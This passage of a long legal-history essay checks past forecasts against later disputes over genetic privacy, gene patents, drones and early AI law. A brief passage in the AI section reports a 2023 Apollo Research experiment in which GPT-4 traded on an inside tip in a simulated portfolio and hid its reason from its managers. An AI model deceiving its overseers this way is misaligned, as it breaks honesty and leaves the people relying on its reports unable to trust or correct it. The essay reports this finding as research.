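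The first GINA case to reach a jury involved a use of DNA testing that no commission had thought of, identifying who kept defecating in a warehouse. Atlas Logistics, which owned the grocery warehouse in Atlanta, asked two workers, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, for cheek swabs and had a laboratory compare their DNA with DNA from the feces. Neither man matched, and both sued. Atlas argued that GINA covered only tests that revealed something about a person's health. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), Judge Amy Totenberg disagreed, because the statute's definition of a genetic test, an analysis of DNA that detects genotypes or mutations, does not mention disease. The jury awarded about $2.2 million, which a statutory cap reduced to $600,000.

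### Illinois puts a price on the question

Illinois has had its own Genetic Information Privacy Act since 1998, and its rules for employers now largely follow GINA's. But under the Illinois Act, a worker can sue without going to an agency first and without showing any loss. The Act sets damages at $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

Hardly anyone used Illinois's genetic privacy law against employers until 2023, when lawyers filed dozens of suits. Most were class actions over family history questions in medical examinations for new employees, and the defendants included Union Pacific and United Airlines. Several judges have let such claims go ahead. The lawyers were responding mainly to a $228 million jury verdict in October 2022 under a similar Illinois law on fingerprints and other body measurements, which showed how much damages of a fixed sum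 per violation could add up to. The defendant in that case was BNSF, the same railway company that had tested its workers' genes. It later settled for $75 million.

The Dollar General case shows how much the remedy matters. Illinois damages for 498 applicants, the number in that case, would total about $1.2 million at $2,500 each, or about $7.5 million at $15,000 each. The actual settlement was $1 million and also covered a second group of applicants with disability claims. Employers in Illinois and elsewhere had been asking about family history for years. The damages clause would have been more useful than the science of testing for predicting the number of lawsuits.

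### Did GINA prevent the harm?

Roberts predicted in 2010 that if genetic discrimination stayed rare, nobody would be able to tell whether GINA had been a triumph or a waste of time. Sixteen years later this is still partly true, though on some points the evidence favours one view or the other.

Those who think the danger was small can cite evidence from before GINA passed in 2008. Hall and Rich found no more discrimination by health insurers in states that allowed it than in states that banned it. More than 30 states had also banned genetic discrimination by employers, some long before GINA, and a critic of the bill told Congress that there had not been one reported case under those laws. Victims may not have sued because they did not know why they had lost their jobs, but Roberts observes that such victims could not use GINA either.

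Employers also have easier ways to guess which workers will be expensive, such as looking at their age and sick leave. A gene that may cause illness in twenty years matters little to an employer if the worker is likely to leave in four.

GINA's supporters can reasonably reply that genetic tests were expensive and fairly rare before 2008, so insurers had little information to misuse. Tens of millions of people have since taken one. The years of little reported discrimination before the law show that insurers and employers did not seek out genetic information when it was scarce, but they are much weaker evidence of what insurers and employers would have done once tests were cheap and common. The seven adverse decisions in the Georgetown study suggest that some insurers would have used the information.

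The later Affordable Care Act makes the question nearly impossible to settle for most health insurance. Since 2014 it has stopped insurers from refusing individual customers or charging them more because of their health. The genome programme's task force had recommended something close to this in 1993, and the rule would protect most people with a risky gene even if Congress repealed GINA. The task force deserves a good grade for recommending such a rule, although Congress adopted it mainly to help people who were already ill.

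In *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, Areheart and Roberts concede that the law may not have achieved one of its main purposes, relieving people's anxiety about medical tests. They defend it as a privacy law that stops employers from collecting sensitive information, regardless of how they might use it. That defense fits the cases well, but Congress gave most weight to a different justification in 2008.

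### The insurance GINA left out

The year 2000 statute looked less important because the claims it excluded had not arrived either. The same check makes GINA look more important, because people did report discrimination in life insurance, which the Act does not cover.

The clearest evidence is from Canada, when it had no law on genetic discrimination. In a study published in 2009, Yvonne Bombard and colleagues surveyed 233 healthy people with Huntington's disease in the family. About 40% reported some kind of discrimination. Insurance was the most common setting, at 29%, and only 7% reported discrimination at work. Respondents more often blamed their family history than a test result. Canada has public health insurance, so the insurance complaints were mostly about life and disability cover.

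Life insurers have more reason than health insurers to care about genes, since they may fix a price for decades. They also fear that people who learn of a high risk will buy large policies without telling the insurer. An American study of 148 people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease gave this fear some support. Those who learned that they carried a gene linked to the disease were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who did not learn their result. So the discrimination in life insurance does not prove that health insurers would have done the same without GINA.

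In 2017 Canada made it a crime to require a genetic test or its result as a condition of any contract, with penalties of up to five years in prison or a fine of one million Canadian dollars. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2020 by five votes to four. Britain relies on an agreement between the government and insurers, who may ask only about tests for Huntington's disease, and only for life policies above £500,000. Australia's insurers adopted a partial ban in 2019, but the government decided it was not enough, announced a full ban in 2024 and introduced a bill in 2025. In the United States, Florida has barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results since 2020.

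The Canadian and British rules cover genetic tests but still let a life insurer ask how an applicant's parents died. If Bombard's respondents were right about why they were treated that way, these rules don't address the more common kind of discrimination, which is based on family history. GINA covers family history but doesn't apply to life insurance.

The main prediction was a false alarm for health insurance before GINA and for employers' use of test results, at least on the scale the forecasters feared. For health insurance after 2008, the fair grade is "unknown". The prediction was a hit for life insurance, but Congress legislated about health insurance and employment.

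### Patents on genes

In the mid-1990s Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, applied for patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, after working out their location and sequence. Some mutations in these genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The patent office began granting the patents in late 1997, and Myriad used them to stop other American laboratories from testing for those mutations. It charged more than $3,000 for a full test. In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of doctors, researchers and patients, some of whom could not afford the test or could not get a second opinion on the result.

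In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA merely by isolating it from the body. A company can still patent complementary DNA, which laboratories make by copying only the parts of a gene that carry instructions for a protein. Competitors announced cheaper tests within hours of the ruling.

The dispute over gene patents was outside the main forecast, though the genome programme's 1990 plan had listed patents. The subject soon split the project's leaders. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew. Watson objected strongly, and the quarrel contributed to his resignation in 1992. The early argument was mostly about whether patents would slow research, so the forecasts were right about the subject but perhaps only half right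 about the plaintiffs, some of whom were patients who wanted a test.

### A cousin's DNA

In April 2018 police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former policeman who later admitted to 13 murders from the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from one of the crimes to GEDmatch, a free website where people look for relatives by comparing the results of home DNA tests. They found distant cousins of the killer, built family trees from public records until they had a suspect, and confirmed the match with DNA from his car and his rubbish.

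The method can identify people who have never taken a test. Later that year, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative of roughly 60% of Americans of European descent.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, partly foresaw this problem in a 1992 report on the use of DNA in criminal cases. The council warned that a near match in a police database could lead investigators to a convict's relatives, and that this raised serious questions of privacy and fairness. It had in mind a database that the state had built from the DNA of convicted criminals. It did not foresee that millions of people would pay to be tested and that some would publish their results to find their cousins.

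In court, much depends on where the DNA came from. The Fourth Amendment generally protects a person's own privacy, and a suspect has no control over a profile that a cousin uploaded. In *State v. Hartman* (2023), a Washington appeals court held that a man convicted of a 1986 murder had no privacy interest in DNA that his relatives had chosen to share on GEDmatch. Courts have also tended to hold that people have no right to privacy in DNA they leave at a crime scene.

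Most of the limits on police searches of genetic profiles have therefore come from companies and legislatures. In 2019 GEDmatch closed its profiles to police unless users opted in, but a Florida judge soon approved a warrant to search all of them. Maryland passed a law in 2021 that requires a judge's approval for such searches and restricts them to serious crimes.

### The sale of 23andMe

The privacy of stored DNA was a concern in the genome programme from the start. In 1995, the health lawyer George Annas and two colleagues at Boston University used the programme's funding to draft a model Genetic Privacy Act, which would have required written permission to collect, store or analyse anyone's DNA. Annas compared a DNA sample to a coded diary of a person's future. The three were thinking of hospitals, researchers and commercial DNA banks. They were right to warn about privacy in general,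 but the largest breach so far happened in a way that would have been hard to foresee before social media.

23andMe sold home tests for ancestry and some health risks. In 2023 hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts. Many customers had joined a feature that showed them their genetic relatives, so those accounts exposed information about 6.9 million people. The hackers offered lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale. Customers sued, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay $30 million.

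23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers as its main asset. GINA restricts what employers and health insurers can do with genetic information, but it does not stop a drug company or an investor from buying it. Federal health privacy rules did not apply, because they cover doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally not companies that sell tests directly to the public. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company from selling the data without each customer's express consent.

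The bankruptcy court had appointed an ombudsman to look after customers' privacy, under a provision that Congress added in 2005. In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit organisation led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder. It promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, which nearly two million had already asked to do. The early reports seem to have missed the possibility that a company holding millions of people's DNA would go bankrupt and sell it. The rule that came closest to dealing with this was the 2005 provision, which Congress had added after a failed online toy shop tried to sell its customer list.

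## Drones: privacy fears and the disputes that followed

In February 2012 President Obama signed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act. It required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, to bring civilian drones into the national airspace by September 2015. Hobbyists could already fly model aircraft, but police forces needed special permission to fly a drone, and businesses could rarely get it. Congress wrote no privacy rules into the act, although privacy worried many people outside the aviation industry.

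The FAA missed the deadline. Its main rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and required pilots to keep the drone in sight and generally below 400 feet. The agency describes its approach as "phased, incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and is still working towards full integration.

### How many drones

The first official estimates were far too low. Schoffstall (2013) quotes an FAA forecast of roughly 10,000 active commercial drones within five years. A figure of 30,000 by 2020 also circulated, which Sclair (2013), in *30,000 drones by 2020*, attributed to the Act. Garvey and Salerno, in *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*, give the FAA's forecast from about that time as 25,000 by 2020 and 30,000 only by 2030.

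By November 2020, almost 1.14 million recreational owners had registered with the FAA. The early forecasts probably left out most hobbyists, so commercial drones are a fairer comparison. In 2017 the FAA expected the commercial fleet to grow more than tenfold in five years, to about 442,000, according to ENR, a construction magazine. That implies a fleet of around 40,000 at the start, four times the number in the 2012 forecast.

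The agency then overestimated drone sales. Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Expects Drone Sales to Triple By 2020* (2016) reports a forecast of 7 million sales in 2020, but the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists only 837,513 registered drones in November 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because hobbyists register once however many drones they own and need not register the lightest ones, but the gap is too wide for these rules to explain fully.

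The forecast of 442,000 commercial drones was more accurate. The register listed 453,635 in November 2025, about four years after the forecast date, though the FAA had also thought 1.6 million possible. New commercial registrations fell from more than 135,000 in 2024 to more than 126,000 in 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth* quotes the agency's view that they have peaked. By 2017 the FAA could extrapolate from some sales and registrations, much as Kahn and Wiener could from a trend in computing power, but people predicting drones' effect on privacy had no similar data.

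### A visible kind of surveillance

In December 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a report warning that cheap drones could make routine aerial surveillance possible for the first time. The ACLU called for police to have a warrant or some other specific justification before using a drone to collect evidence, and for limits on how long they could keep the pictures.

The same month, the law professor Ryan Calo made a more unusual forecast in *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst*. He thought widespread use was inevitable because drones were cheaper than helicopters, and that American privacy law would do little to stop it. In 1986 the Supreme Court had let police look into a suspect's backyard from a plane without a warrant, and in 1989 it let them look through gaps in a greenhouse roof from a helicopter. Police could presumably do the same with a drone.

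He nevertheless thought drones might improve privacy law. Warren and Brandeis could point to a photographer at a society wedding, but most modern privacy violations happen on distant computers, where people can't picture them. People would see drones overhead and feel watched, regardless of what happened to the recordings. The backlash could force courts to reconsider the rules that allowed the surveillance.

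A Predator B belonging to the border agency had already helped a North Dakota sheriff arrest suspects on a farm after a quarrel over stray cows. A judge later refused to dismiss the charges, finding that the drone had no bearing on them. Calo (2011) suggested in *To Catch With A Predator* that domestic drones might "paradoxically help drag privacy law into the twenty-first century".

Richard Thompson of the Congressional Research Service was more cautious. His September 2012 paper on police drones reviewed the Supreme Court's cases on homes, gardens, open fields and tracking devices. He concluded that a court's ruling on a drone's use would probably depend on where it flew, how sophisticated its sensors were and how long the surveillance lasted, which was sound advice but committed him to very little.

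At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Patrick Leahy, the committee's chairman, said he was convinced that domestic drones would affect the everyday lives of millions of Americans. Benjamin Miller, who ran the drone programme of a Colorado sheriff's office, described more modest uses, such as searching for missing people. His office's small drones cost about $25 an hour to fly, compared with at least $400 for a piloted aircraft. Calo, who also testified, wrote in *How To Regulate Drones* (2013), published that month, that drones had "captured the public imagination" but that it was still unclear what lawmakers would do.

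### Warrants first

Many lawmakers acted before their local police had drones. Seattle's police had bought two with a federal grant, but the mayor cancelled the programme in February 2013 after protests. That spring Virginia barred its police from using drones for two years, except in emergencies such as a search for a missing child. Other states, including Idaho, Florida, Tennessee, Oregon and Illinois, passed laws that year requiring a warrant for many police flights.

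Florida's statute prohibited police from using a drone to gather evidence without a warrant, unless someone's life was in immediate danger or another exception applied. Anyone the police watched illegally could sue, and prosecutors could not use the evidence. By about 2020, at least 18 states required warrants for some kinds of police drone surveillance. Congress considered similar bills but did not pass a general rule.

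These laws were clearly anticipatory and closely followed the ACLU's advice, but they only partly fulfilled Calo's forecast. He had complained that American privacy statutes responded to particular incidents, as when Congress protected video rental records after journalists obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Most of the new laws were just as narrow. They restricted police drones but not other kinds of surveillance, so police in some states needed a warrant to use a drone but not to use a helicopter with a better camera.

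### Is a toy an aircraft?

The early court cases were mostly about the FAA's powers. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam model plane weighing about five pounds around the University of Virginia to make a promotional video. The FAA proposed a $10,000 fine for reckless flying, alleging that he had flown through a tunnel with cars in it and made someone duck. An administrative judge dismissed the case in March 2014, reasoning that if a model plane counted as an aircraft, the FAA could also regulate paper planes.

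The National Transportation Safety Board reversed the judge's decision that November in *Huerta v. Pirker*. The statute defines an aircraft as any contrivance used or designed to fly in the air, and the board saw no exception for small ones without a pilot aboard. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing. The board's ruling gave the FAA a way to punish dangerous drone flights before it had written rules for drones. It also supported the view that destroying somebody's drone is a federal crime, since a law against sabotage covers all aircraft.

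The 2012 Act forbade the FAA to make any rule about model aircraft that met certain conditions, but in December 2015 the agency required hobbyists to register. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court struck down the requirement as it applied to hobbyists like him. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that statutory interpretation "does not get much simpler". Congress restored the requirement seven months later in a defence bill. The FAA (2023) explains that it then extended existing registrations by three years, which left about 800,000 due for renewal in December 2020.

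Cities wanted their own drone rules. Newton, Massachusetts, required owners to register with the city, banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission, and required the city's permission to fly over public land at any height. Because the FAA generally kept small drones below 400 feet, a pilot who obeyed both sets of rules could fly almost nowhere in the city without permission. Michael Singer, an FAA-licensed drone pilot, challenged four of the ordinance's provisions, and in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal judge held that federal law preempted all four.

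One of the clearest privacy claims came from drone users. In January 2021 the FAA published a rule requiring most drones, from September 2023, to broadcast their position and that of their controls, so that the police could find the person flying them. Tyler Brennan, who owned a shop for drone racers, argued that this was tracking people without a warrant. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected his general challenge. The judges reasoned that a drone's flight is usually visible to people nearby and that its pilot has little claim to keep the location secret while flying. They left room for a later challenge by someone whose data the government had misused.

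Those who forecast privacy problems had expected the question to be how to protect people on the ground from drones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had testified at the 2013 hearing, did ask the courts to make the FAA write privacy rules. A federal appeals court dismissed its second suit in 2018 because EPIC could not identify a member who had been harmed, or was about to be harmed, by the lack of such rules.

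### Shotguns and property lines

In the summer of 2015, William Merideth used a shotgun to shoot down a drone that had crossed onto his property in Kentucky. The police charged him with firing a gun in a populated area, but a state judge dismissed the charges, saying the drone had invaded his privacy. Skorup (2020) reports in *Drone Technology, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities* that Merideth had complained to the police about an earlier drone and then done some legal research. He defended himself on television by citing the *Causby* case.

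The drone's owner, John Boggs, sued for $1,500 and asked a federal court to declare that he had been flying lawfully in federal airspace. In *Boggs v. Merideth* (2017), the judge dismissed the suit without deciding where Merideth's property ended, so the best-known drone dispute produced almost no law on the subject. Boggs's claim for the damage was an ordinary one under state law, and federal aviation law would come up only if Merideth used trespass as a defence.

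The Uniform Law Commission, which had written the 1922 law on aeroplanes, drafted model legislation that might have settled the matter. Under the draft, anyone flying a drone below 200 feet over private land without permission would be trespassing. The FAA and drone companies objected. By 2019 the drafters had replaced the 200-foot limit with a list of factors for deciding whether a flight had substantially interfered with the owner's use of the land. Property rights advocates then criticized the new version as too weak, and the commission withdrew it before a vote.

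The disagreement is partly about what landowners own. Defenders of the revised draft argued that *Causby* protects landowners' use of their land but does not give them a right to exclude harmless aircraft. They also feared that delivery routes would be impossible to plan if every owner could close the air above their land. Skorup thinks that landowners own the lowest airspace and that courts should presume that regular flights below 200 feet are trespasses. To avoid most lawsuits, he proposes that states and cities lease routes above public roads.

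The Transportation Department told congressional auditors in 2020 that navigable airspace for drones begins at zero feet, or "the blades of grass". A federal judge in Connecticut had doubted such claims in 2016, in *Huerta v. Haughwout*, a case about a young man who had filmed his drones firing a handgun and a flamethrower. The judge made him answer the FAA's subpoenas, but said it was "far from clear" that Congress meant to regulate everything airborne on a person's own land.

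Some states and towns have meanwhile set their own limits on drone flights. Skorup lists a Nevada law that restricts flights below 250 feet once the property owner has objected, and a Colorado town's general ban on flying within 40 feet above rooftops. Louisiana treats flying over someone's property without permission as criminal trespass, and a court there convicted a man in early 2020 for flying a camera drone above a neighbour's land. Earlier fears about trespass were largely unfounded for aeroplanes, but there have been at least some cases now that aircraft can hover beside a window.

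### Who may take the picture

Laws meant to protect privacy soon led to disputes about speech. In 2013 Texas made it an offence to use a drone to photograph people or private property with intent to conduct surveillance. The law also restricted flights below 400 feet over prisons and certain industrial sites. It exempted many users, including estate agents and university researchers, but not journalists. After one newspaper photographer filmed the scene of a fatal apartment fire, police warned him that he might be breaking the law.

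The National Press Photographers Association and others sued in 2019, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and that only the federal government could restrict airspace. Skorup notes that they still conceded that a state could use its ordinary powers against voyeurism and trespass. They won in the trial court, but in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023) a federal appeals court upheld the law. The judges held that flying a drone is not itself expression. They treated photography as protected, but thought the state's interest in preventing aerial surveillance was strong enough to justify the law. They also held that federal law did not override the no-fly rules, which is hard to reconcile with the broadest reading of the Newton decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

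Calo expected newspapers to use drones and ordinary people to resent it. The conflict in Texas was similar, except that the legislature acted first and the photographers became the plaintiffs.

Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen the dispute in *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024). Michael Jones, a North Carolina photographer, sold aerial images and wanted to offer maps from which customers could measure distances and areas. The state's licensing board for engineers and surveyors told him that this was surveying, which he had no licence to do. He replied that he was only giving people information about land. A federal appeals court sided with the board, holding that the licensing rule mainly regulated professional conduct and satisfied a fairly lenient test under the First Amendment. The dispute was about the boundaries of an old profession, so studying licensing boards would have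 helped a forecaster anticipate it more than studying cameras.

### Junk cars in Michigan

The case closest to the feared lawsuit against a government grew out of a zoning dispute over old cars in Long Lake Township, near Traverse City, Michigan. The township settled the dispute with Todd and Heather Maxon in 2008, but later suspected them of storing more scrap than the settlement allowed. The property was hard to see from the road, so the township hired a company to photograph it with a drone, without a warrant, in 2017 and 2018.

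Michigan's Court of Appeals held in 2021 that the township had needed a warrant for its drone flights. The judges thought that a low-flying drone, which can go almost anywhere cheaply and quietly, intrudes more than the planes and helicopters in earlier U.S. Supreme Court cases. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), however, the Michigan Supreme Court did not decide whether the flights were illegal and let the township use the photographs either way. It reasoned that courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct in criminal cases, and that the harm of excluding it in a zoning dispute would outweigh the benefit.

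In a similar case, the ACLU sued Sonoma County, California, in 2025 over its use of drones to look for building and land-use violations. The 2011 to 2013 debate was mostly about crime and protest, and these two cases suggest that participants paid too little attention to planning inspectors, who have many properties to check and small budgets.

Perhaps the most important recent ruling on aerial surveillance involved piloted planes rather than drones. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company whose planes photographed about 90% of the city every second in daylight. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, because police could use the stored pictures to reconstruct people's movements over many days. Calo had mentioned in a footnote that the law might change if courts accepted that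 long observation in public can amount to a search. The court largely accepted this idea, relying on a 2018 Supreme Court decision about mobile phone records.

### Airports, jamming and Chinese drones

Drones caused more trouble for airports than for courts. In December 2018, reported drone sightings at Gatwick, near London, affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The police never found a culprit. They arrested a local couple who were not involved, and later paid them £200,000.

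Sightings are poor evidence of how often drones endanger aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* counts 1,860 sighting reports to the FAA in a recent year, and describes an airliner crew's report of hitting a drone near San Diego in April 2026. Neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence of a collision. But drones have certainly hit some aircraft. In January 2025 one punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, and the drone's operator pleaded guilty to a federal offence.

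For years American police could do little about a drone in the wrong place except look for the pilot. Shooting it down risked breaking the law on aircraft sabotage, and jamming its radio link is normally illegal. Between 2016 and 2018, Congress gave a few federal agencies the power to disable drones. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended such powers to state and local police forces and to prisons. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, issued guidance on using these powers, according to its fact sheet (FCC, 2026).

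The government's other security concern was where drones came from. Calo had expected American police, scientists and newspapers to use drones like the military's. But a large share of the drones Americans bought were small consumer models from DJI, a Chinese company that launched its popular Phantom in January 2013. The Pentagon put DJI on a list of companies it accuses of supporting China's military, and the listing bars the Pentagon from contracting with them. DJI denies that China's military owns or controls it, and sued over the listing.

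A trial judge ruled against DJI in 2025. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* that a federal appeals court sent the case back in August 2026. The court rejected three of DJI's arguments but found no public explanation of how the company contributes to China's defence industry. The trial judge may now look for one in the classified record.

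The FCC imposed a much wider restriction on 22 December 2025, when it stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their main components. Most wireless devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The reasons in its fact sheet, FCC (2025), include possible attacks, unauthorised surveillance, data theft, and the harm that dependence on foreign drones does to American manufacturers. People could keep flying the drones they owned, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved.

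The ban has many exceptions. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* explains that American-made drones are exempt if more than 65% of their components by cost are domestic. Toys are exempt if they weigh less than 150 grams, carry no camera and fly for less than ten minutes, among other conditions. Foreign makers can seek conditional approval by promising to move production to the United States. Existing models may receive software updates until at least January 2029.

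The FCC has since proposed further restrictions. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) describes a July proposal to stop imports and sales of previously approved equipment from nine companies. A second proposal, four days later, covered foreign drones with features such as thermal imaging or the ability to fly in swarms. Neither proposal would stop people from flying drones they already own.

The main forecasts of 2011 to 2013 missed the restrictions on foreign drone makers. The privacy risks they described involved American police, companies and neighbours seeing the pictures. The FCC's action has limited which drones Americans can buy far more than any privacy lawsuit has.

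### Few suits and more flights

Courts have decided few cases about drones spying on people, but that is weak evidence that the privacy forecast was wrong. Calo also predicted that existing law would not forbid most of the spying. If he was right, people would seldom have a claim worth bringing, and suits would be rare even if surveillance were common. Many people would also never learn that a drone had filmed them, and an arrested suspect who did might plead guilty without contesting the evidence.

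The state warrant laws may have prevented some disputes. The Maxon and Sonoma cases both arose in states without such laws, but two cases are far too few to prove an effect. Most of the other states without warrant laws have produced no well-known case either.

Flight counts are better evidence of surveillance than lawsuits. In October 2018 Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls, often ahead of officers. *Wired* analysed nearly 10,000 of these flights in 2024 and found that poorer neighbourhoods had more drone flights overhead. Many flights answered real calls for help, and the police say the drones let them avoid sending officers unnecessarily. But the drones also carry cameras over the homes of people who have not called. A local newspaper publisher sued for a month of the footage, and in 2023 a California appeals court held that the city could not treat all of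 it as automatically exempt from disclosure.

About 1,400 American police departments had drones in 2023, by the ACLU's count, but only around 15 had permission to fly them beyond the operator's sight. The FAA simplified the application in 2025, and hundreds of departments have since obtained permission. The old restriction was a safety rule, but it also limited how much police drones could see by keeping most of them close to an officer. Calo noticed this in 2011, when he wrote that agency rules, rather than privacy law, were holding drones back.

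The FAA proposed a broader change in August 2025, a rule that would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight without individual waivers. By law it must issue the final version by 7 December 2026. The rule was still under White House review on 3 December, where it had been since July, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Pilots of ordinary aircraft also object to the rule, because some planes that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Amazon was already expanding drone delivery to nearly 500 cities in August 2026, before the rule was final, as Gunn (2026) reports in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*.

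Calo correctly predicted that drones would spread and that federal privacy law would be weak against them. His prediction that they would provoke wider reform was perhaps half right, since states passed statutes. We don't yet know whether the fear of constant surveillance was justified. It may prove right but early, since long flights over homes are only now becoming routine. Neither Calo nor the ACLU said when it should have come true.

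Calo also described how the backlash might fail to appear. Governments could introduce drones at large events that needed extra security and then leave them in place, so that people got used to them. He thought this less likely than drones quickly filling the sky, because it would take a deliberate, coordinated effort. Florida amended its warrant law in 2021 to let police fly drones over crowds of 50 or more. Illinois did something similar for parades and festivals in 2023, a year after a gunman killed seven people at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park.

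## Artificial intelligence: early forecasts and the disputes of 2023 to 2026

Lawyers had been writing about artificial intelligence for decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They mostly imagined robots, or programs built for one task, such as driving a car or sorting job applications. ChatGPT is a chatbot based on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. People soon used it for purposes as different as legal research and companionship, and few early forecasts had allowed for one product with so many uses.

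### Robots as legal persons

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether a program could become a legal person, an entity that can hold rights and owe duties, as a company can. He called the question "only theoretical" and illustrated it with an imagined program that manages trusts. At first the program does the paperwork and a human trustee checks it. Later it invests better than people do, and one human signs documents for thousands of trusts. Finally, someone names the program as trustee to save the human's fee.

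Solum thought the program could meet most claims against it by buying insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. He found punishment a harder problem, because switching off a program would not deter anyone. He also noted that the law already allowed people to sue the manufacturer when such a system malfunctioned.

Automated services now invest many people's savings, but a licensed firm still owes the legal duties. In a footnote, Solum suggested that a capable program might break securities law on its own initiative by using inside information. In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 run a simulated share portfolio. The model traded on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its managers.

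In February 2017 the European Parliament went further and asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars. The Parliament mainly had physical machines in mind. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, cites the committee report behind the resolution and says that "robot trader" is a poor name for share-dealing software because nothing about it is mechanical. More than 150 experts signed a letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

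The question did reach the courts, though mostly in disputes over patents and copyright. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named one AI system as an inventor and another as the author of a picture. Federal appeals courts rejected the claims in 2022 and 2025 because the statutes require a human inventor or author. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline suggested in its defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

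Two American states ruled out AI personhood when hardly anyone had asked their courts to grant it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes a 2022 Idaho statute that denies personhood to AI, animals, nature and inanimate objects, and a similar 2024 statute in Utah. The Idaho sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. The Utah sponsor said his bill defined a person as a human being, "and that's it", although companies are still legal persons there.

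### Self-driving cars

In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed replacing much of American accident law. According to a review in Jotwell, they expected automated cars to cut accidents by as much as 80 to 90%, after a "long and uneven" transition. Under their plan, ordinary negligence law would continue until highly automated vehicles made up 25% of the fleet. After that, manufacturers would pay for every injury those vehicles caused, through a common fund, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The plan resembles the one the Columbia committee proposed in 1932, except that manufacturers would pay instead of owners.

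*Commuting to Mars*, a reply by Ryan Calo, who had earlier made the forecasts about drones, questioned whether people would still own cars and expected companies or cities to own fleets instead. Calo recalled that in the 1990s the Department of Transportation had expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and had paid for a well-publicised demonstration in 1997. A liability law written for that system would have been of little use for the cars that engineers later built.

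Other writers feared that injury suits would ruin the autonomous vehicle industry. They wanted Congress to preempt most state claims and pay victims from a fund like the one for vaccine injuries. In *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, Johnson (2021) thought this danger was largely speculative, because road tests had produced few claims and court rules made it hard to combine many different accidents into one suit. He also worried that a fund might weaken companies' incentive to build safer cars.

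So far Johnson has been right. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with her family within weeks, and prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, faced action mainly from regulators. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the next year.

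The largest verdict concerned Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake but requires the driver to watch the road. In 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, while Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

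Injured people have been able to sue a car's maker for negligence since *MacPherson*, so the Tesla suit needed no new law. It also concerned the mixed period, for which Abraham and Rabin wanted to keep the existing rules. Their main forecast is not yet due. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By its own figures, they have had roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, but its thousands of cars are a tiny part of the national fleet. Waymo owns these taxis, as Calo expected.

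### Software that rejects job applicants

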